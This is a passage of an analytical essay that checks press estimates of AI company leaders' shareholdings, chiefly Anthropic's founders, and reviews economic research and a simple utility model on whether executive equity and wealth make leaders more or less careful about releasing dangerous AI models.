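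An unauthenticated ownership table, such as the one that circulated for OpenAI in April 2026, gets an E. A genuine table would be nearly as reliable as a filing, because a company uses it to decide who gets paid, but an outsider can make a convincing fake in a spreadsheet.

### What the rich lists got wrong about Anthropic

To value a stake in a private company, compilers of rich lists need the company's valuation, which comes from a funding round, and the fraction a person owns, which is often a guess. Anthropic declined to comment to Forbes or to Bloomberg, whose estimate Oninvest relayed.

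In late May 2026, just after investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Forbes estimated that each founder owned slightly more than 1.7% of it. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic's seven cofounders each see net worth more than double to $16.6B* (2026) puts each founder's resulting fortune at $16.6 billion. In the same week, Bloomberg put each stake below 1% and its value at about $8 billion, as NDTV reported, which is roughly half the Forbes estimate.

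The prospectus later made it possible to check the Forbes and Bloomberg estimates. Investors in the May round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, and Dario Amodei held 240.6 million shares at the end of September. If he held about as many in May, his stake was worth $14.2 billion, or 1.5% of the company. On that assumption, Forbes's estimate was about 17% too high and Bloomberg's about 44% too low.

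Forbes later cut its estimate to just over 1.6% and $15.5 billion, the figures in Inshorts' *Wealth of 7 Anthropic co-founders surges to $15.5 billion each*. The dollar figure was still 9% too high for May. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gave Amodei the same $15.5 billion in August. By then it was probably about right, because stock awards that Anthropic approved for its staff after June implied that the share price had risen to roughly $64.

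Private shares are hard to sell, so a cautious valuer may discount the headline price. Forbes apparently applied no discount, because $16.6 billion is 1.72% of the full $965 billion valuation, which matches the percentage it published. Bloomberg may have applied one, but even a full 1% stake without a discount would have been worth only $9.7 billion, so its main mistake must have been underestimating how much the founders owned.

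Anthropic's board applied a discount when it valued the company's shares for its accounts. Protos calculated the board's price for September 30 as about $71.43 a share by dividing a $2 billion expense for donated shares by the 28 million shares donated. Nine days later, Nasdaq Private Market, which arranges trades in private companies' shares, indicated a price of $85.10. Amodei's stake was worth $17.2 billion at the board's price and $20.5 billion at the Nasdaq Private Market price. News during those nine days may explain part of the gap.

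Anthropic's listing removed most of the guesswork. Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* reports Bloomberg's estimate of $166 billion for all seven founders at the first day's close of $97.17. Their remaining shares were worth $162.6 billion at that price, and they had just received about $2 billion in cash from the offering. Earlier sales could account for the small remainder. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sold shares in tender offers in June 2025 and April 2026, which may also be why their holdings are the two smallest.

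Altman's wealth is harder to check because no filing covers it. Forbes put it at $3.5 billion in May, all from investments outside OpenAI. The four stakes with published values on the list shown in court add up to about $2.5 billion at the end of 2025, and he has hundreds of other investments, so the estimate was plausible. It now looks low if his Helion stake alone was worth at least $4.1 billion after the June funding round. His debts and the outside money in his funds would reduce the total.

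### Three correct percentages for one stake

Press reports give Amodei's 237.3 million shares after the listing as 3.2%, 1.8% or 1.3% of Anthropic. All three figures are correct because each is calculated using a different number of shares as the denominator.

| Shares counted | Number | Amodei's percentage | Value of all of them at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares only | about 7.4 billion | 3.2% | about $0.6 trillion |
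| All shares outstanding | 13.20 billion | 1.8% | $1.10 trillion |
| Those, plus options and unvested stock units | 16.04 billion | 1.5% | $1.33 trillion |
| Those, plus shares reserved for future awards | 18.09 billion | 1.3% | $1.50 trillion |

The 3.2% figure, which Financial Express copied from the prospectus, leaves out the non-voting shares that Amazon, Google and others hold, so it is useful for working out votes but not wealth. The other share counts come from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a blog post that would be weak evidence alone, but they are consistent with better sources. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* gives a value of about $1.1 trillion before dilution and $1.5 trillion after.

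Unlike most fully diluted figures, the $1.5 trillion in the headlines includes about 2 billion shares that Anthropic has set aside for awards it has not yet granted. Without those shares, Amodei's fully diluted stake would be about 1.5%.

Combining a percentage from one row with a valuation from another can produce a wrong figure. For example, multiplying 3.2% by $1.5 trillion would give Amodei $48 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* correctly values his shares at $19.7 billion at the offering price, less than half that amount. Multiplying the number of shares by the price per share avoids this error.

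### The first day of trading

A similar mix-up made Anthropic's first day on the stock market look like a crash. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion and then "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close", which would be a fall of about 37%. But the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13%.

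The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives both closing values, $1.75 trillion fully diluted and $1.27 trillion on shares outstanding. Cameron's account evidently uses the fully diluted count for its starting value and shares outstanding for its final one. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, an AP report in Korea JoongAng Daily, uses the fully diluted count for both values and reports a fall from $2.01 trillion to $1.75 trillion. On shares outstanding, the fall was from about $1.46 trillion to $1.27 trillion.

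The $1.63 trillion reported for December 3 is also close to the value of the shares outstanding. The fully diluted value that day was about $2.2 trillion, higher than at the opening on the first day.

Even when the share count is correct, the value of a stake depends on when the shares are priced. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* gives a closing price of $82.79 for November 25, while the low reported for that day was $73.85. Amodei's stake was worth $2.1 billion more at the close than at the low.

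### Sam McCandlish's missing shares

Press counts of McCandlish's pre-listing shares differ by about 12 million, worth roughly $1.5 billion at the December 3 price. Mint's article on the first version of the S-1 gave him 231 million, the fewest of the seven founders. Financial Express's copy of the amended prospectus lists 243,383,850, which makes him the second-largest holder.

Mint's article is inconsistent, since it also says the founders other than Brown hold at least 232 million shares each. But iefimerida gave the same minimum when describing the first filing, so an error at Mint doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. The two articles share enough details that both may have relied on the same earlier report. Alternatively, the first filing may have left out some of McCandlish's shares and the amendment added them. The later figure is the better one to use, and subtracting the 3,378,378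 shares he sold from it leaves exactly the 240,005,472 listed for him after the offering.

Press rankings of Amodei differ too. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* names five founders with more shares than he has and omits McCandlish, while the table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Amodei first because it includes the charitable shares.

Smaller errors are common. CBS News pairs Jack Clark's share count from before the offering with the value of the shares he kept afterwards, a mismatch of about $280 million. Kommersant's *Каждый из основателей Anthropic получит по $250 млн в ходе IPO* gives the founders 51.1% of the votes, but its own figures imply 61.1%, so one digit was probably mistyped.

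### Musk's 46.4% and 48.4%

Musk's reported stake in SpaceX rose from 46.4% in June, according to Hindustan Times, to 48.4% in August, mainly because the August filing counted his 350 million options. Under US rules, a person beneficially owns any shares they can get within 60 days by exercising options.

Adding those shares to both Musk's holding and the company's total would raise his stake from 46.4% to about 47.8%. The rest of the increase must come from a different count of SpaceX's total shares.

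Both percentages also include his restricted shares, so Chowdhury's figure of $906.9 billion for the whole holding is about a quarter higher than the $720 billion that does not depend on targets.

### The six leaders compared

The table covers each person's stake in the company they lead or work for. It leaves out Musk's Tesla shares, his restricted SpaceX shares (except in the voting column) and Altman's outside investments. Economic shares are percentages of shares outstanding, except that Musk's also includes his vested options. The grade applies to the evidence for the holding, so the value of a holding graded A can still be months old.

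Altman has confirmed under oath that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI, but its size is not public, so his row is mostly blank. The rows for Hassabis and Suleyman are blank because no published figure for either man's holding is good enough to grade.

The gaps between the other three are far larger than any of the errors above. Musk's exposure is more than three times Zuckerberg's, which is more than seven times Amodei's. The executives whose rows are blank probably do not have fortunes on that scale. Hassabis would need about $29 billion of Alphabet stock to match Amodei's exposure, more than 50 times the amount Bloomberg estimates Pichai and his wife own.

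| Leader and company | Economic share | Voting share | Value and date | Effect of a 10% change | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | no direct stake | | | | B |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | about 39% | over 82% | $720 billion, mid-August 2026 | $72 billion | A |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 13.5% | 60.8% | $219 billion, December 2, 2026 | $21.9 billion | A |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 1.8% | 1.6%, plus one of seven votes in the LLC that casts 50.1% | $28.7 billion, December 3, 2026 | $2.9 billion | A |
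| Demis Hassabis, Alphabet | | | | | |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | | | | | |

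## Whether equity changes the risks executives take

The size of a chief executive's stake isn't enough to tell whether owning it makes them more or less careful with a dangerous model. There are too few heads of frontier AI companies to compare statistically, but economists have studied executives at drug makers, device makers, polluters and banks.

### Owners, managers and everyone else

Most of this research starts from agency theory. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more principals engage an agent to act for them and make some of their decisions. A chief executive is the agent of the shareholders, but also has interests of their own, and so will sometimes make choices the shareholders would not.

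Jensen and Meckling's main example is an owner-manager who sells part of the company. While he owns all of it, each dollar of company money he spends on his own comfort costs him a dollar. Once he owns only 95%, it costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more. At 2%, it would cost him two cents. They think a bigger problem is that a manager with a small stake may stop looking for profitable new ventures, because finding them is hard work. Owners can monitor the manager, and the manager can accept restrictions to reassure them, but both cost money and neither works perfectly.

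Equity reduces the conflict between managers and owners, which is why investors worried about Altman's lack of it. It does not directly protect people outside the company. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company $1 billion and do $3 billion of expected harm, of which the company would bear only $500 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Shareholders would gain $500 million from the release. A manager who owned 10% of the company would gain $50 million, while one on a fixed salary would gain nothing. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, the manager with the 10% stake would lose $200 million and have a strong reason to wait.

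*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2026) makes this point about companies in general. It quotes Milton Friedman's view that managers should make as much money as possible "while conforming to the basic rules of the society". That protects the public only if the rules work, and the paper cites abundant evidence that law enforcement often fails to deter companies from causing serious harm.

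Jensen and Meckling discuss a case in which lenders bear the losses. An owner puts $10,000 into a company, borrows $100 million and spends the money on a project with a 10% chance of returning $500 million and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The project returns $50 million on average, half of what it costs, but the owner risks only $10,000 for a 10% chance of keeping $400 million after repaying the loan. Lenders anticipate this, so they refuse the loan, charge more or restrict what he can do with the money. The people whom a dangerous AI model might hurt have no contract with its developer, so they can't do any of these things.

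### Delta and vega

Researchers describe an executive's equity incentives with two numbers. Delta is the change in the executive's wealth when the share price changes, usually by 1%. Vega is the change in wealth when the share price becomes more volatile, usually stated for a one-percentage-point rise in annualized volatility.

A chief executive whose company's shares cost $100 might have to choose between two plans. In a year, the shares are equally likely to be worth $90 or $110 under the cautious plan, and $60 or $140 under the bold one. The average is $100 in both cases, but the volatility is 10% under the cautious plan and 40% under the bold one.

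An option with a strike price of $100 pays either nothing or $10 under the cautious plan, an average of $5, and either nothing or $40 under the bold plan, an average of $20. The table shows the results for a million shares or options, with delta calculated under the cautious plan.

| Holding | Average payout, cautious plan | Average payout, bold plan | Delta | Vega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million shares | $100 million | $100 million | $1 million | zero |
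| 1 million options, strike price $100 | $5 million | $20 million | $0.55 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 million options, strike price $10 | $90 million | $90 million | $1 million | zero |

The bold plan quadruples the average payout of the options with the $100 strike price but adds nothing to the average payout of the shares or the options with the $10 strike price.

A high vega therefore gives an executive a clear reason to take risks. Armstrong, Larcker, Ormazabal and Taylor (2013) explain that the effect of a high delta is ambiguous. An executive with a lot of stock gains more from anything that raises the price, but one who dislikes risk also has more reason to avoid big swings. In their study of misleading accounts, they found that executives with a high vega were more likely to misreport, and that delta explained little once they had taken vega into account.

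*Managerial incentives and risk-taking* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2006), the standard study of business decisions, found that chief executives with a higher vega spent more on research and development and less on property and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more. It also found an effect in the other direction, with riskier companies' policies tending to lead to a higher vega and a lower delta for their executives. A simple correlation between options and risk would mix the two effects, so Coles, Daniel and Naveen adjusted for the second when estimating the first.

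None of these choices is dangerous to the public. Research is risky for shareholders because it may produce nothing to sell, but a company can spend heavily on research and still test its products carefully.

A change in American accounting rules allowed a better test of cause and effect. From 2005, companies had to deduct the cost of stock options from their reported profits, and they granted fewer options. If options cause risk-taking, companies should have become more cautious. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) reviews the results, which conflict. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu found little sign of safer investment or borrowing. Others found that oil and gas companies hedged more and that companies switched to longer-term debt.

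### Product recalls

The best-known study of equity and safety, *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015), followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. Product recalls were more common at companies whose chief executives had received a larger share of their pay in options over the previous two years.

Raising options from 25% to 75% of a chief executive's pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If that is a relative increase, a company with a 10% chance of a recall would have a 13.5% chance. A board should worry about that difference, though most companies would still have no recall that year.

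Founders who still ran their companies were "more or less immune" to the effect, according to an article for the researchers' university (Gilroy, 2015). The researchers suggest that founders care more about protecting their company than about a large payout. Another possible reason is that a founder who already owns many shares barely notices a yearly grant of options. The first explanation would be reassuring about AI founders, but if the second is right, the finding doesn't show how their existing shares affect them.

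Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A company recalls a product when it finds a fault and admits it, so a careful company and a secretive one can both have few recalls. Companies run by founders might make fewer faulty products or might be slower to admit faults.

*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (2023) addresses the second possibility. It examines how long companies took to act in each of 2,144 recalls by 50 listed medical device makers between 2002 and 2015. It reports that recalls were slower at companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes, and that the difference was greatest for the most dangerous faults.

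This result is more relevant to AI founders than the one about options, because it concerns ordinary ownership and a leader's response to a known danger. The large owners' delays are financially odd because they cost those owners money. Investors punished slow recalls more than fast ones, especially when the fault was severe. However, the data include only cases that ended in a recall. If some companies waited and avoided a recall, waiting may have been more profitable than these cases suggest.

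The large owners may have convinced themselves that the fault was less serious than it was. Kevin Mayo, who led a separate study of chief executives' tenure and consumer product recalls, told Carrier Management (2022) that reluctance to recall may be a bias executives "are not even aware of", though he had no data to show whether it was conscious. He gave the example of Peloton, which hesitated to recall its hazardous treadmills under its founder, John Foley.

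### Workplace injuries and pollution

Chircop and colleagues studied 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018, using official records of violations of safety and labour law. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's vega was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so this is roughly one extra violation a year for every 37 companies.

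They traced the effect to lower spending on safety and heavier workloads for employees. Violations also fell after the 2005 accounting change reduced the use of options, which makes it more likely that options were partly responsible. The average penalty was only $148,000 a year, which gives shareholders little reason to object to violations, and companies with many violations were more profitable.

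Pressure from investors can have a similar effect. Caskey and Ozel found that injuries are more common at companies that only just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, according to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers. Those companies also seemed to cut safety spending and increase workloads. An executive with no shares may do the same to keep investors happy and avoid dismissal.

*Executive Compensation and Misconduct* (Minor, 2016) examines violations of environmental law by about 1,500 large American companies from 1996 to 2006. It estimates that switching a chief executive's equity pay entirely from stock to options raises the odds of breaking the law by 42% to 65%. A 10% chance of a violation would rise to about 14% or 15%. Total fines would nearly double.

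Minor's example is an oil spill at BP's Prudhoe Bay field in Alaska. Prosecutors estimated that poor maintenance had saved BP $9.6 million. The spill then cost it at least $605 million, mostly in construction work. But because the saving was almost certain and the spill was only a risk, skimping on maintenance would have been profitable on average if it had raised the chance of such a spill by less than about 1.6 percentage points. This calculation excludes the damage that BP never paid for.

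Minor compares options with stock, so his results do not show that stock is safer than a salary. Bouwmeester and Matthaei, in *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, come closer to comparing equity with salary. In 25 years of American data, they found more violations at companies that paid executives more in equity, and fewer at companies whose fixed pay was high for their size. This supports the case for salaried leaders, though companies that pay high salaries may be more law-abiding for other reasons.

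The evidence is mixed. Chircop and colleagues describe work by Bouslah and others that linked a high vega to irresponsible corporate behaviour before 2007 but found no link afterwards. Bouslah and others attributed the change to closer scrutiny of executive pay and greater concern for reputation. Irresponsible behaviour can also affect pay incentives. *When the EPA is in play, risk-taking goes away* finds that boards reduce the reward for risk in executives' pay after a company fails to comply with air quality rules.

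*Rewarding Green Goals* (Loaiza and Probst, 2026) found no significant change in greenhouse gas emissions at companies around the world that introduced environmental bonuses for executives between 2015 and 2024. The bonuses were usually a small part of total pay. A safety bonus of a few million dollars would probably have as little effect on an executive with billions of dollars of stock.

### Did the bankers of 2008 lose or win?

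The 2008 financial crisis destroyed companies whose leaders owned a lot of their stock. If personal losses make people careful, the banks whose leaders owned the most stock should have done relatively well.

*Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared chief executives' incentives before the crisis with their banks' performance during it. Banks whose chief executives had interests closest to those of shareholders did no better than others, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Banks that relied more on options and cash bonuses, which were popularly blamed for the crisis, did not perform worse than others.

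The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash, and they lost enormous sums. An earlier version of the study by Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no sign that they had hedged. Their large stakes gave them a reason to avoid disaster but did not help them foresee it. Many would presumably have sold if they had understood the danger, so they seem to have believed in their own bets.

Bebchuk and his co-authors wrote in the Financial Times (2009) that the top executives of two failed investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had been "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by" their leadership. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) calculates that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at each bank received cash from bonuses and share sales totaling about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers. These sums exceeded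 the value of the shares the executives had owned at the start of the period, so they came out well ahead even though the crash left their remaining stock nearly worthless.

Both accounts can be true, because they measure from different dates. A banker might start with $50 million of shares, take out $200 million in cash over eight years, and still hold $300 million of shares when the bank fails. The failure would cost him $300 million, but he would still have the $200 million in cash, four times what he started with. Bebchuk and colleagues studied only two companies, both chosen because they collapsed, so their totals may not be typical of banks.

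The $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns averages $280 million for each of the five executive posts, about what each Anthropic founder received from selling shares on one day in November 2026. But the founders kept nearly all their shares, so if Anthropic collapsed, they would lose a much larger part of their wealth than the bankers did.

### Reading evidence in one's own favour

Agency theory assumes that executives know the odds and choose what suits them. A chief executive deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold often doesn't know the odds and must first interpret unclear test results. Experiments on self-serving judgment show how a person's interests can distort this kind of interpretation.

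*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of these experiments, which used a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to play the motorcyclist or the driver, and gave both sides the same case papers. Everyone then guessed how much a judge who had read the same papers had awarded, with a small bonus for an accurate guess. The motorcyclists' guesses were about $14,500 higher on average than the drivers'.

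The pairs then tried to settle, and both participants lost money if they failed. When participants learned their roles before reading the papers, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterward. The roles and evidence were the same in both versions, so the difference came from reading the papers with a side to defend. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people give more weight to information that helps them.

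Participants did not seem to notice that they were doing this. Telling them about the bias barely reduced it, because they expected their opponent to have it. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced it much more.

A similar bias can prolong disputes outside a courtroom. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ran bargaining games in which failing to agree led to a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer the more each side's idea of a fair deal favoured that side. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of wage talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the same bias among experienced negotiators.

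Auditors are a closer comparison, since their job is to make an impartial judgment about a company that pays them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which professional auditors assessed ambiguous accounts. Some were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that an outsider had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts, although no real client or fee was involved.

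These experiments support the concern behind zero equity, that people can lean toward a profitable answer without being dishonest. They also weaken the case for zero equity as a remedy, because a few dollars or an imaginary employer was enough to bias people, and the experiments do not show that the bias grows with the sum at stake. Altman has almost no stake in OpenAI, but he has a role to defend and wants the company to succeed, so he may interpret a test result much as an owner would.

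The courtroom experiment suggests a different remedy, settling the standard before anyone knows which answer they want. Before training a model, a company can set its danger thresholds and decide which test results would count as crossing them. Deciding on the standards after training, as Altman described to the Senate for GPT-4, leaves more room for bias. The company could also ask the people who favour release to write down the best reasons against it.

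### What carries over to founders

Most of the research on safety is about options, but Zuckerberg and Amodei hold almost only ordinary shares, which have a vega close to zero. The findings on recalls and pollution are therefore weak evidence about either man. Musk's vested SpaceX options also have almost no vega because their strike price is far below the share price, as with the $10 options in the example.

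The findings apply better to awards that pay out if the company succeeds but cost the executive nothing if it fails, such as Musk's restricted SpaceX shares and Pichai's performance stock. If OpenAI's board gave Altman options at the current share price, nearly all his direct equity would have a high vega. He would then have more reason to take risks than if the board gave him shares of the same value.

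The sizes of these effects do not apply to AI founders. Chircop and colleagues measured ordinary differences between chief executives of listed companies, most of whom have far less at stake. Scaling their 6.7% figure up to a $29 billion holding would be meaningless. The effect might level off, since someone with $29 billion has little use for more money, or it might depend on pride and control as much as on money.

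The study of medical devices is the best match for a founder with a large block of shares, and its result is the most worrying. The chief executives in that study had a regulator watching them and patients who could complain. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model usually has only its own test results, and nobody has been hurt yet, which makes it even easier for a founder to conclude that the danger is small.

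## Whether wealth can sway a choice that could ruin its holder

According to the ruin argument, wealth cannot bias a chief executive's judgment about whether a model could end humanity. A chief executive whose model kills everyone dies too, and no fortune would make up for that mistake.

Sam Altman accepts that an AI disaster could ruin him too. Asked at a Wall Street Journal event whether he had a bunker, he said he had "structures", but that "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," Business Insider reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

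Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they anticipate a reader asking why anyone would build such a thing, since "If everyone dies, they die too."

Sundar Pichai has applied the argument to humanity as a whole. He said in June 2025 that if the danger is high, then at some point "all of humanity is aligned in making sure that's not the case" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). That requires people to recognise the danger in time and someone to pay for safety that benefits everybody. Jason Matheny, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), calls extinction risks "market failures" because a person who spends money on prevention gets no noticeable benefit from it.

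Yudkowsky and Soares reject the ruin argument, and so does the researcher Katja Grace. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), she describes someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or call off the project, and who sees a 1% chance that the model will destroy humanity. If they value humanity's future at ten times their own career, avoiding the risk is worth a tenth of their career to them. Calling off the project would set their career back by more than that, so they deploy the model.

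Altman also seems to doubt that fear of death is enough. In September 2026 he said that people in his position "cannot let egos or incentives for profit or anything else get in the way" of preventing extinction (TimesLIVE, *OpenAI’s Altman calls AI extinction risk ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). He would not need to give this warning if fear of death already kept profit from swaying them.

### How much risk a fortune could justify

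The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. A simplified version of his model can be applied to one selfish person. Suppose a gamble kills the person with probability *p* and otherwise makes them richer. If death is worth zero, they should accept when

(1 − *p*) × *u*(after) > *u*(now),

where *u* is utility, a measure of how good a year of life is at a given level of spending. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

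*p*\* = 1 − *u*(now) ÷ *u*(after).

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. If average consumption is set to 1 and a year at that level is worth 6, two possible utility functions are the logarithmic *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c* and *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. The second has a relative risk aversion of 2, so extra money loses value faster as a person gets richer than it does under the first.

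If the gamble raises consumption by 10%, the value of a year to an average person with logarithmic utility rises from 6 to 6 + ln 1.1 = 6.095, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6 ÷ 6.095, or about 1.6%. For someone who consumes 1,000 times as much, or $40 million a year, the value rises from 6 + ln 1,000 = 12.908 to 13.003, and the highest acceptable risk is about 0.73%. The table also shows results for a risk aversion of 2 and for a rich person who has given away 80% of their fortune and consumes 80% less.

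| Consumption before the gamble | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 times the average | 0.73% | 0.0013% |
| 200 times the average, after giving away 80% | 0.84% | 0.0065% |

The rich person is more cautious under both assumptions. With logarithmic utility, a 10% rise is worth 0.095 units to anyone, but the rich person has a more valuable life to lose. With a risk aversion of 2, the same rise is worth only 0.00009 units to the rich person, a thousandth of its value to the average person. Jones also concludes that rich people should be "much less willing" to gamble with their lives.

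These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows which utility function describes Dario Amodei or Elon Musk, and the limit depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the gamble multiplied the rich person's consumption by ten, the limit would rise to 15% with logarithmic utility, but only to 0.013% with a risk aversion of 2. A leader who delayed one model for a few months would rarely lose a prize that large.

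Under logarithmic utility, giving away 80% of a fortune does not reduce the temptation, because a 10% rise in what remains is still worth 0.095 units. The highest risk of ruin the donor would accept for that gain rises slightly, from 0.73% to 0.84%, because the donor has a little less luxury to lose. The pledge does reduce the number of dollars the donor stands to gain, though. In this model, it would make no difference to a founder who never planned to spend the pledged money, because they would live the same way with or without the pledge.

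The model supports the ruin argument, since a very rich person has little reason to risk death for slightly more money. In the model, though, that person considers only their own life. A 0.0013% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 100,000 expected deaths, and a 0.73% chance to more than 58 million. The mathematician Olle Häggström does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million risk in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) and gets 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He is wary of relying on such calculations when the probabilities are tiny, but he thinks they deserve serious weight.

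A benevolent planner, who counts everyone's welfare, would accept far less risk than a selfish person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that such a planner would often give up a substantial share of the world's consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible.

### Misjudging the odds

Nobody can measure the chance *p* that a particular model will destroy humanity, so a leader has to estimate it before comparing it with any limit. Self-serving judgment could distort that estimate even if the leader would never knowingly trade their life for money.

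How far leaders must underestimate a risk before they will accept it depends on how risk-averse they are. Suppose the evidence points to a 1% risk. A rich person with logarithmic utility only has to lower the estimate to 0.7%, while one with a risk aversion of 2 has to shrink it almost 800-fold. But even the second person can proceed if they decide that there is no danger. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says there is a "0% chance" that the world will end by 2030. He may sincerely believe it, but he also runs a company worth about $5.3 trillion that sells chips to AI developers.

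Wealth has evidently not persuaded Amodei or Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that the danger from AI is negligible. Amodei is the best example, since he has a large stake in Anthropic yet has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Hubinger estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

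However, both still work on the technology. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". These estimates cover the whole technology over several years, so a leader could hold one and still think the next model is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many leaders accept the arguments in the abstract but do not really expect to die.

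Fear of death does not guarantee good judgment. *If Anyone Builds It* lists inventors harmed by their own work, including Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed in 1930 when his experimental engine exploded, and Thomas Midgley, who was poisoned by the lead he insisted was safe. The list is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are, because it leaves out careful inventors. But it does show that people can be wrong even when they have everything to lose, as many bankers were in 2008.

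The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel. Some of its physicists worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but Häggström quotes them as calling further work "highly desirable" in their report. The scientists held no equity in the project and would have died with everyone else, yet they went ahead with the test in July 1945 without waiting for certainty.

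Yudkowsky and Soares also propose a selection effect, in which people who fully understood the danger did not start AI companies, and those who did start them had convinced themselves that things would be fine. If so, taking away a leader's shares would not correct their estimate of the danger, because they were already optimistic before they became wealthy.

### Harm that falls on other people

The ruin argument applies only to disasters that would affect the leader. Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, is less afraid of extinction than of "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". A wealthy executive would probably survive most disasters of that kind.

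Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing one of the disasters in the next table, and the leader is as likely to die in it as anyone else. The last two columns show whether a rich leader who cared only about staying alive would accept that risk for a 10% gain, using the limits of 0.73% and 0.0013%.

| Disaster | Leader's chance of dying | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
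| Cyberattack that kills 10,000 people | 1 in 80 million | accepts | accepts |
| Pandemic that kills 1% of humanity | 1 in 10,000 | accepts | refuses |
| Human extinction | 1 in 100 | refuses | refuses |

Even the more cautious leader would accept the risk of the cyberattack, since their own chance of dying in it is about a thousandth of their limit. In practice, rich people may also be safer than average. Fortune (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever told OpenAI's scientists in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," a shelter the public would not have had. He thought the scientists would need protection because governments would want the technology so badly.

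Huang gives the best reply, that unsafe products ruin companies. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance AI* quotes him as saying that if Nvidia stopped deploying its products safely, "our value would be diminished". The model partly supports this. If a disaster would leave the leader alive but cut their consumption from 1,000 times the average to 10 times, they would accept at most a 2% chance of that loss to gain 10% with logarithmic utility, and about 0.09% with a risk aversion of 2.

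The prospect of financial ruin makes a leader with a large stake more careful, but only if people can trace harm to the company and make it pay. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack may never reveal which chatbot it was. Even a company that collapses can't lose more than it is worth, however large its victims' losses are.

### The belief that a rival will go ahead

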